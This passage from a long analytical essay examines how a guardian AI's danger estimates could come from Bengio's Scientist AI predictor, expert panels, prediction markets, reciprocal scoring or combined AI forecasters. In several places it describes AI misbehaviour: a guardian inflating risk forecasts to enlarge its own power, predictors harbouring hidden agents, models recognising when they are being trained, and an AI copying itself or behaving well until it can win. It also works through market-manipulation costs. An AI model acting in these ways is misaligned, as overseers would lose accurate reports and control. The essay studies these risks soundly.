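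The guardrail also treats doing nothing as the safe choice, which it often isn't for a guardian. In the power-grid example, disconnecting the control systems cuts the chance of a successful attack from 12% to 3%. A guardrail that checked only for blackout risk might block the disconnection. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding action is risky need a separate analysis.

### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

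Training involves chance, because developers start with random settings and feed in the data in a random order. Two runs with the same data can therefore produce different predictors, and one of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering at all. They prove that

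Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Randomly initialised predictors can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the Bayesian target. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C_bad is instead a million, the bound is 100% and therefore useless.

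A trained predictor must fall in one of the accuracy bands, and within each band the chance that it's dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall chance can't be higher. Training is supposed to make predictors more accurate, and comparing predictors within the same band shows whether it also makes them more dangerous.

The hard part is showing that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

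### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

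They offer this number only to give a sense of scale. It depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent, which their theorem doesn't assume. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has a blind spot that makes slow manipulation look like friendliness. That blind spot could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once, and R_shell would then be around one in a thousand.

An appendix contains a geometric version of the argument. Suppose there are 1,000 independent ways for a predictor to be wrong, ten of which matter for a certain harm, and a predictor is dangerous only if those ten account for at least 10% of its total squared error. If errors fall in random directions, the ten will account for 1% on average, and fewer than one predictor in 10^31 will be dangerous. A real predictor could be wrong in far more than 1,000 ways, which would make dangerous ones even rarer.

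Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this argument can fail if errors are concentrated on questions where training barely penalises them. This could easily happen with questions about rare catastrophes, so the design requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm.

A more basic problem for a guardian is that the argument covers only harms that require many mistakes or very large ones. Under the simple budget rule, a single forecast of 12% instead of 2% gives the guardian ten extra units. Predictors that make one such mistake are probably not rare.

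### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that helps with prediction. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because dangerous predictors are a tiny, intricate group.

Critics suspect that if a predictor acquired a stake in events, it wouldn't be by accident. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, discussed on LessWrong, considers whether a predictor might choose its outputs for their effects. One reader objected that developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations, not by confining an agent and asking it for forecasts. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be an agent, because agents are more general than collections of rules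 of thumb.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden agent would still have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause harm, and that predictors that make such mistakes are rare among those of similar accuracy. This argument assumes that R_shell is small. If most highly accurate predictors contained an agent, dangerous ones might be common in the most accurate bands, which would make R_shell large even if training did not favour them.

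Experiments could disprove the two assumptions more easily than confirm them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. If testers examined 1,000 and found none, they could be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous predictors was below about 0.3%. To show that it was below one in a million, they would need about three million predictors and a test that never missed a dangerous one. Measuring R_shell is harder still, because it concerns predictors before training, and random networks are almost never accurate enough to fall in the bands that matter most.

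Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the Bayesian posterior, so if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, the trained system will eventually be safe too. But real training always stops before the answers reach the posterior, and even a guardrail with perfect estimates might let small risks build up. For example, if 100 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of a catastrophe and the effects add up, its probability rises from one in a million to about 2.2%.

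### A cautious estimate of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses how likely a particular action is to cause harm, which the bound on dangerous predictors doesn't cover. The paper assumes that one of several theories about the world is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could let the wrong theories outweigh the correct one. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but it would give a far-fetched theory as much influence as a plausible one. The paper therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

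Suppose there are three theories about a suspicious laboratory:

| Theory | Probability after the evidence | Chance of a catastrophe if true |
|---|---|---|
| A: it makes vaccines | 90% | 0.5% |
| B: it handles dangerous viruses carelessly | 9% | 12% |
| C: it makes weapons | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of a catastrophe, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 2%. One of the paper's two main rules is to multiply the last two columns for each theory and use the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.45% for A, 1.08% for B and 0.5% for C, so the cautious estimate is theory B's 12%. The paper proves that an estimate made this way will eventually be at least as high as the true risk, if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source.

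The other main rule works even if the source changes over time. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *a* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Theory B has 9/99 of that total, or 9.1%, and theory C has 1%. If *a* is 4%, the rule keeps A and B and gives an estimate of 12%. If *a* is 0.9%, it also keeps C and gives an estimate of 50%.

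People choose *a* according to how sure they want to be of keeping the true theory. The paper proves that the true theory's probability has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its starting value. If the true theory started at 10%, people could be 90% sure of keeping it by setting *a* just below 1%, but they would then have to use the 50% estimate. With *a* at 4%, they would get the more convenient 12% estimate but could be only about 60% sure that it was high enough. If the true theory isn't on the list, neither rule guarantees anything.

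Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in 10,000 runs of a simple game. In each run, an AI had up to 25 turns to choose between ten options with unknown rewards, and the game exploded if a reward was too high. When *a* was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and few rewards. At middle values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. At high values, it usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50% chance of exploding. The test also showed that limiting the risk of each action separately can leave the total risk high. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

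The second rule can also help the guardrail block tampering with records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when the system will record it. The two agree until somebody tampers with the records, so data from before the tampering can't show which is correct. If a is small enough, the rule keeps both theories. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

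### Caution and self-serving inflation

A cautious forecaster and a self-serving one can report the same number. In the first section, a guardian that set its own budget did best by reporting 12% when the true danger was 2%, and the cautious estimate for the laboratory is also 12%. They can be told apart by changing the circumstances:

| What changes | Cautious estimate | Self-serving estimate |
|---|---|---|
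| Nothing | 12% | 12% |
| The budget for each point of danger doubles | 12% | 22% |
| New evidence rules out theories B and C | 0.5% | 10.5% |

The cautious estimate depends on the evidence and on a level of caution that people chose openly, while the self-serving estimate depends on what the guardian stands to gain. They also differ about the guardian's own actions. Caution raises the estimate of the harm that a raid on the laboratory might do, but a guardian that wanted to carry out the raid would understate that harm.

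But a simple budget rule would give the guardian 12 units in either case. Designers could therefore use the plain 2% estimate to set the guardian's budget and keep the cautious method for judging the harm its actions might do.

The 2026 design also requires that the predictor rarely be confident when the evidence doesn't justify it. At one possible setting, the predictor fails if it reports less than 5% when the posterior is above 10%, or more than 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Reporting 2% when the evidence supports 12% is therefore a failure, but the reverse is not. For rare dangers, this standard protects against misses but does little to prevent false alarms.

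### Beliefs without words and threats without data

A network might detect a threat but never express it in an answer. AI researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and that the predictor scores worse if those reasons don't support its conclusion. They acknowledge that this leaves out any knowledge the network can't put into words. They argue that their bound still applies because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to many coordinated mistakes. That argument again depends on such mistakes being rare.

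Another objection is that data and computing power are limited. Bengio and colleagues reply that their claims about accuracy hold only as both increase, and that people should leave wide safety margins and withhold answers when the predictor is very unsure. They add that a lack of data doesn't give the predictor a reason to steer events. This answers the worry about motives well, but a guardian's overseers would still have to decide what to do when the predictor gave no answer.

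The design also assumes that the same causes operate in the future as in the past. This seems reasonable for a new virus, which would spread by familiar biological processes, but less so for an AI that behaves unlike any earlier one.

### What the safety argument excludes

The argument covers only harm that a predictor causes through goals of its own, not harm from unintended errors. Suppose the data support a 12% danger when the real figure is 2%. The predictor reports 12% and the guardian gets ten units too many, but the predictor still counts as safe because the theorem defines safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the true probability.

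The argument also does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor or choose its data to get a particular answer. A government that wanted a stronger guardian could fill the dataset with alarming reports and leave out the reassuring ones. Separating claims from facts would help only if the predictor could detect the biased selection.

The guarantee does not cover several interacting predictors either. A guardian's designers might want more than one so they could compare forecasts, but Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a group of safe predictors is safe. Predictors trained on the same data would also tend to share mistakes.

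Lu and Bengio present Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent checks, limits on what an AI can access, and monitoring it can't detect.

### Progress towards a working system

The July 2026 paper sets out what a Scientist AI must do, but it contains no implementation or tests. For example, it doesn't provide a finished method for sorting claims from facts. LawZero's list of publications in late November 2026 included no test of a trained Scientist AI either.

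The list does include an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which is common in training. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognise that it's being trained. If so, good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, which could make a future Scientist AI harder to test.

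LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine essay from November 2026. The first would be a guardrail for other companies' models. The full design wouldn't start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining one with their method could provide early evidence.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. In April 2026, Bengio discussed the project on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The host, Rob Wiblin, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million and would need billions to train a system as large as the leading models. Critics think the system may arrive too late to matter.

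In the same interview, Bengio described a plan to turn the predictor into an agent. The system would estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve a user's goal safely, then use those estimates to choose an action. Bengio believes the same kind of guarantee would hold, but the July paper doesn't cover this version. If designers used it as a guardian, they would put forecasting and action back into one system.

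## Human panels and prediction markets

Nobody has built Bengio's disinterested predictor, but people already forecast catastrophes. A guardian AI's designers could get the danger estimate from a panel of people or from a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. Both have track records, mostly on questions about elections, wars and the economy. Much less evidence exists on how well they estimate small probabilities of events that have never happened.

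### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-range questions, and 89 experts, about 30 of them in AI. In a four-stage process, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote up the arguments on each side, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

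Participants estimated the chances that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years (a catastrophe) and that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive (extinction). The table gives the median forecasts.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
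| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Under the simple budget rule, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 would give the guardian a budget of 0.38 units, and the AI experts' estimate would give it 3 units. Whoever chose the panel could therefore change the budget eightfold without influencing anyone's forecast.

This gap remained after months of discussion. In a follow-up project with 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute found an even wider one. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides looked for questions that could be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. Survival until 2030 won't settle the argument, because on the tournament's forecasts it would favour the superforecasters' view over the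 experts' by a factor of only 1.0002.

The two groups agreed more about what to do. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, both gave the largest share to AI. A human reading the forecasts could take this agreement into account, unlike a rule that converts a probability into a budget.

A panel also can't discuss everything openly. The tournament's funders worried that questions about engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked them in a separate survey instead of the main event. A guardian's panel would often face this problem, and greater secrecy would make its arguments harder for outsiders to check.

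### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had badly underestimated AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

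Both groups had also been too optimistic about climate technology, and their overall accuracy was almost identical, so these results give little support to the experts' view of AI risk. The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. A guardian's board therefore can't settle whether the danger is 0.38% or 3% by picking the panellists with the best records.

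Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who always put the chance of catastrophe at zero would have an equally good record until the first catastrophe. The panel's median beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, so a board should use the median rather than look for one outstanding forecaster.

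The forecasts can also go out of date. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the danger assuming that artificial general intelligence, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. Someone who now expects AI to advance faster than the panel did in 2022 has reason to treat all its original numbers as too low, although the two groups' estimates would still differ widely.

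### People and AI forecasters

Until recently, accuracy was a good reason to prefer human forecasters to AI. The platform Metaculus has tested this by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to AI bots. It compares the professionals' median forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their performance on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio, so a tie scores zero.

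In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20, meaning the professionals typically gave the right answer about 22% more probability than the bots did. In spring 2026, they scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

Other comparisons point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, although it extrapolated from human forecasts last collected in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people came first and second in the spring Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and an AI came third. De Neufville (2026), who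 was working with one of the competing AI companies, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer cup by late August. Agence France-Presse reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places in September.

The questions in these contests are more like "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver this quarter?" than "Will an engineered virus kill a million people?" They are settled quickly, and there is usually plenty of relevant data. A tie on such questions doesn't show that people and AI would judge an unprecedented 2% danger equally well, but it does mean that a board can no longer assume a human panel is more accurate. The better reasons to keep a human panel are that its members may make different mistakes from an AI forecaster and that the public can hold them to account.

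People are also slower than bots. In the spring contest, the professionals had three days for each question and the bots had an hour and a half.

### What a panellist stands to gain

Panellists don't receive the guardian's impact budget, but they may still have reasons to sound alarmed or calm. An expert on AI risk may depend on grants that grow with public concern, while an expert at an AI company has an interest in playing down the danger. People who already think the danger is large are more likely to enter the field, so a panel of experts could be honest and its estimates could still skew high. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where things mostly stayed the same, and one who wrongly calls extinction very unlikely will never have to admit the mistake, because nobody will be left to point it out. The tournament's results can't show how much of the disagreement comes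 from these pressures and how much is honest.

A guardian would give panellists another motive to misreport, because they would know how their forecasts would be used and, like Boutilier's weather forecaster, would have an interest in the decision. Someone who feared the guardian more than the pandemic could report 1% instead of 2% to keep it switched off, and someone who feared the pandemic more could report 12%.

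Taking the median forecast gives some protection against a biased minority. Suppose five honest members of a nine-person panel report 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the other four all report 12% to make the guardian act. The average is 6.7%, but the median is 4%, which is still an honest member's forecast. If one of the honest members also switches to 12%, the median jumps to 12%. The median also gives no protection if the people who chose the panel, or the profession it came from, are biased in one direction.

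Publishing each member's forecast would let outsiders look for bias but also put pressure on members. A panellist who gives a pandemic a 2% chance may fear being remembered as the person who dismissed it, while hardly anyone remembers who raised a false alarm. The body that pays the panel could keep individual forecasts secret for a few years and score them privately in the meantime.

### How a price becomes a probability

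In the simplest prediction market, a "yes" share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 62 cents therefore implies a probability of 62%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% expects to make 8 cents on each share, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The price settles when no trader with money available expects enough profit to make another trade worthwhile.

A prediction market doesn't need anyone to pick a panel, and it gives people who know something a reason to reveal it. But its price gives more weight to traders with more money. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tell journalists in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* that quoting the odds is closer to quoting a source than to citing a measurement.

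Extinction is the hardest event for a prediction market to price, because a share that pays out only after everyone has died is worthless and will trade near zero whatever the danger. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets for places in a refuge, which people would want more as the danger grew. Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* (futarchy is government by prediction market) that this would leave a deeper problem, because traders who overestimate the danger lose a little money every year and eventually run out, while those who underestimate it make a little every year until the catastrophe. If the true risk is 2% a year, someone who bets that it's zero has an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss.

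Markets also price small probabilities badly because bets tie up money. If the true risk for the coming year is 2% but "yes" shares cost 5 cents, a trader can buy "no" shares for 95 cents that will be worth 98 cents on average, a return of 3.2%. If a bank pays 4% and the market pays no interest on deposits, the trader earns more at the bank and has no reason to correct the price. The "yes" price would have to rise above 5.8 cents before buying "no" shares earned more than the bank. For a ten-year question with the same 2% total risk, it would have to rise above 34 cents.

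### The price of a false alarm

Anyone who wants the guardian to act can buy "yes" shares to push the price up. This is worthwhile if they value the guardian's extra power more than the money they lose on the shares.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a common pricing rule that makes the loss easy to calculate. A program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares and sells "yes" shares at a starting price of n/(n + y). When a trader spends x dollars, the program adds x shares to both piles, then gives the trader "yes" shares until the product of the two piles returns to its original value. The program charges more for each "yes" share as it has fewer left.

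If a program's market holds 686,000 "yes" shares and 14,000 "no" shares, the price is 2%. Raising it to 12% costs $22,189 and buys 442,804 "yes" shares. If the true risk is 2%, these shares will pay $8,856 on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is $13,333. The simple budget rule then gives the guardian ten extra units, which makes the purchase worthwhile for anyone who values a unit at more than $1,333. Smaller lies cost much less per percentage point. Raising the price from 2% to 3% produces an expected loss of only $595, which fits the result in the first section that even a small stake produces some exaggeration.

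Real markets are in a similar range. Ibrahim and Zaki studied 173.7 million trades on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, and estimated the net buying or selling that usually accompanies a five-point price change. Where they could detect an effect, the median was $21,773. The median ranged from $5,171 in the most obscure fifth of markets to $56,927 in the most prominent fifth. These are amounts traded rather than lost, since a manipulator can sell the shares afterwards. A guardian's market would be prominent, but $57,000 is very little to a government or company that wants a powerful AI to act against a rival.

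A deeper market would cost more to move. To deter someone who would gain $1 billion from a false 12% forecast, the program in the example would need to be about 75,000 times larger, with shares worth about $2 billion at the opening price. Somebody would have to provide that much money for each danger on the board's list.

The usual defence against manipulation is other traders. If the price is 12%, anyone who knows that the true risk is 2% can pay 88 cents for "no" shares worth 98 cents on average. These traders profit from the manipulator's losses, so an attack may even draw in better-informed traders and make the market more accurate. If they brought the price back to 2% every day, holding it at 12% for a month would cost the manipulator about $400,000. But this defence only works if traders know that the price is wrong, and the guardian may have the best evidence. Traders also need time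 to correct the price. If the guardian can act as soon as the price reaches 10%, the manipulator can buy, wait for the guardian to act, and sell. The manipulator gets all its money back if nobody else has traded in between and the market charges no fees.

A guardian's market also gives manipulators a way to raise false alarms at little risk. Bets in the market are conditional on the guardian only monitoring, so if the guardian acts, the market would normally cancel them and return the money, as decision markets do. A manipulator would therefore risk a loss only if the false alarm failed to make the guardian act.

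### How quickly prices recover

Markets recover from manipulation at widely varying speeds. In a 1998 experiment, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Many economists concluded that manipulation doesn't last.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long manipulation affects prices in 817 markets on Manifold, where users traded in a play currency they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move. The gap between the raised and lowered prices started at ten points and shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after a month, and 5.6 after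 60 days. A smaller experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

Their explanation is that traders learn from the price. Someone who sees it rise may think the buyer knows something, and raise their own estimate. Prices recovered more fully in markets with more traders and more activity, and in markets where Metaculus had published a forecast on the same question. A guardian's board could therefore make its market harder to manipulate by publishing a panel's forecast beside the price, as long as the panel didn't just copy the price.

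Most of these markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and five points is a modest change. Traders might find a jump from 2% to 12% suspicious and reverse it sooner. But if a guardian's market recovered at the same rate as those on Manifold, a price pushed from 2% to 7% would be at about 5.8% a week later, and the guardian would still have nearly four extra units.

Even a very fast price recovery doesn't help if the manipulator can predict when the price will be read. In 2026, Polymarket offered bets on the price of Bitcoin over five-minute periods. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) shows that some traders placed bets and then traded Bitcoin in the last few seconds to win them. The Bitcoin price recovered within ten seconds, but by then they had won. In August, Polymarket began settling these bets on the average price over 60 seconds, and the same traders' profit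 fell from $3,168 to $6 for each period they manipulated. They were changing the outcome rather than the odds, but a guardian's designers could use the same remedy by averaging a market's price over days or weeks.

A manipulator can also plant false evidence instead of trading. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) describes a stunt with fake polls that raised this fear before the US midterm elections, although the stunt may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. Honest traders who believe a fake report will move the price themselves, and they won't move it back until somebody exposes the fake.

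### Paying people to predict each other

Some questions may never have a visible answer, such as whether humanity will survive to 2100 or what would have happened if the guardian had not intervened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for such questions. Organisers randomly divide forecasters with excellent records into separate teams and reward each team for accurately predicting the other's median forecast. The scores are ready within days, even for a question about the next century.

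If the members of the other team are careful and have seen the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess at their median is usually their own best guess at the truth. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. The teams could agree in advance to say 5%, or everyone could pick an obvious round number without thinking. Karger and colleagues require separate teams because they want rules that make such strategies impractical or unattractive.

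Reciprocal scoring gives people little reason to reveal what only they know. If a panellist learns from a friend in a laboratory that the danger is 12%, when everyone else's evidence points to 2%, the panellist will get the best score by predicting 2%, because the other team hasn't heard the news. The method would suppress the kind of warning that a guardian most needs, unless the panellist cared more about the truth than the score.

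The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a version of reciprocal scoring for its forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, both far below their groups' medians. If people who are better at predicting others are also better at predicting the world, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. But the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so the scores may partly measure how well people know their friends' opinions.

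Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a silver standard and say trust in it should depend on how well it predicts things people can check. They suggest using it alongside ordinary scoring on questions that will have answers.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does reward private knowledge. It works as follows:

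1. The market opens with a starting probability, such as 2%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know, and reports a new probability.
3. After each report, a random draw ends the market with a fixed chance, such as 1%.
4. The last forecaster's report, r, takes the place of the outcome.
5. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone before them receives a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast towards r.

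If a forecaster changes the probability from q₀ to q, the payment is

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − q₀)].

Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. A forecaster who raises the probability from 2% to 4% earns 0.008 if the market ends at 4% and 0.065 if it ends at 12%, but loses 0.006 if it ends at 2%. The panellist with a friend in the laboratory now has a reason to speak up, because later forecasters can take the report into account.

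This ability to influence later forecasters also tempts people to mislead them. Under the payment formula, people who agree on an extreme probability earn more than people who agree on a moderate one, so a forecaster might exaggerate to move the final report toward an extreme. To counter this, the design puts at least k people between each paid forecaster and the end of the market. If those people bring enough new information, their evidence outweighs the exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with a large enough k, honest reporting is an equilibrium.

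The number of people required depends on how much each person knows. In the earlier example of the suspected weapons laboratory, each clue doubled or halved the odds. If each person has one clue of that strength, the formula in the proof requires 62 later forecasters to guarantee that an exaggerated report shifts the expected final forecast by less than one percentage point. If each clue multiplies or divides the odds by nine, 11 are enough. A market with a 1% chance of ending after each report would have 100 reports on average, but 46% of such markets would end by the 62nd report and pay everybody the flat fee.

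The proof assumes that all the forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs, and know this about each other. Different clues must lead to different forecasts, and no clue can be worthless or overwhelming. Most importantly, the clues must be independent once the truth is fixed. For example, if the laboratory is harmless, one person's misleading clue must not make another's more likely.

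Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose ten forecasters have all heard the same rumour about the laboratory, and the rumour is twice as likely to circulate if the laboratory is making weapons. The rumour should raise the probability that it is making them from 2% to about 4%. But if each forecaster thinks they alone have heard it, each doubles the odds again, and the tenth report is 95%. If the market ends near 95%, those who qualify for accuracy payments are well paid. Someone who spotted the mistake could correct the forecast, but would profit only if later forecasters agreed.

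The standard proof that ordinary prediction markets reward honesty also assumes independence, as Srinivasan and colleagues note. But in an ordinary market, a trader who bets against a rumoured attack will win if it doesn't happen. Errors are harder to notice with reciprocal scoring, because two teams that have heard the same rumour give similar forecasts and get excellent scores.

A self-resolving market also has no defence against a forecaster who cares more about the guardian's powers than about the payment. Nothing outside the market corrects a distorted forecast, and the last forecasters get the same fee whatever they say. The random ending prevents a manipulator from planning to be last, but not from joining the market many times under different names. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that related methods have been tested only a few times, with mixed results, and that very rare,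 extreme outcomes may be especially hard to handle.

### Betting on near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Armstrong suggests keeping the bets tied to real events by having people bet on near-catastrophes, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biological laboratory. People survive these events, and they happen repeatedly, so traders who underestimate the risk lose money as regularly as those who overestimate it.

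The guardian's board would still have to turn near misses into a probability of catastrophe. If the market forecast is four serious laboratory accidents next year, and one accident in 200 leads to a catastrophic pandemic, the probability of catastrophe is about 2%. If one in 33 does, the probability is nearly 12%. The market can forecast the number of accidents, but someone has to use other means to estimate how often an accident leads to a catastrophe. The method therefore depends more on a stable, known relationship between near misses and catastrophes than on independent forecasters.

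That assumption is reasonable for meteors, since astronomers can work out how often a rock that passes inside the Moon's orbit would hit the Earth instead. It's much weaker for a deliberate attack, where the attacker may give no warning, and for an AI that behaves well until it can win. Someone who wants the guardian to act could also stage a near miss, such as a minor laboratory accident. That might be cheaper than moving the market price, and the resulting bets would still settle correctly.

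### Which threats leave time for people

These methods take time, and whether a guardian can wait for them depends on the threat. The tournament lasted about five months, professional forecasters in the Metaculus contest had three days for each question, and a market price that someone has manipulated can stay wrong for weeks.

| Threat | Possible warning time | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
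| Asteroid | Years | Hold a full tournament and run markets |
| Secret weapons programme | Months | Question a panel repeatedly as evidence arrives |
| Spreading pandemic | Days | Call a standing panel at once |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Hours | Review forecasts made in advance |
| AI copying itself onto other computers | Minutes or hours | Set limits beforehand |

In a pandemic where cases double every three days, 1,000 cases become 2,000 while the panel deliberates for three days. That delay may be acceptable if it produces a better estimate. Designers might protect a prediction market from manipulation by averaging its price over 30 days. This would make the market safe enough to use for an asteroid but useless for a fast outbreak, because cases would double ten times in those 30 days, from 1,000 to about a million.

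For threats that unfold within hours, a panel can answer the board's questions in advance. It could spend months on questions such as "If these sensors show that an intruder controls three power stations, how likely is a national blackout within a day?" When the sensors detect such an intrusion, the AI forecaster already has the panel's answer and only has to judge how closely the real event matches the description. If the panel hasn't imagined an attack, the AI forecaster must make the whole estimate, and people can check it only afterwards.

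## Combining forecasters and measuring their independence

When a threat moves too fast for a human panel, a guardian AI's designers can still consult several AI forecasters instead of one. If one mistakes a vaccine laboratory for a weapons programme, the others may outvote it, but only if they don't make the same mistake. Current language models often make the same mistakes as one another.

### The effective number of forecasters

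Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, one forecaster's error doesn't help to predict another's. If ρ is 1, their errors rise and fall together exactly. Averaging the n forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent ones. This is the effective number of forecasters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula's use for votes to work by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. Ten forecasters with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or 1.8. Adding more brings the number closer to 1/ρ, which is 2, but never past it.

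The limit exists because averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 3 percentage points, the average of ten independent forecasts is typically wrong by 0.9 points. If the forecasters' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the average is typically wrong by 2.2 points, and using a thousand forecasters would only reduce that to 2.1.

Correlation also doesn't detect a constant bias. If every forecaster overstates every danger by ten points and their other errors are independent, ten of them count as ten independent forecasters, but their average is still ten points too high. A board has to check the average error as well as the correlation.

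For yes-or-no warnings, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two systems make the same mistake. If one forecaster misses a fraction p₁ of real threats and another misses p₂, both miss

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

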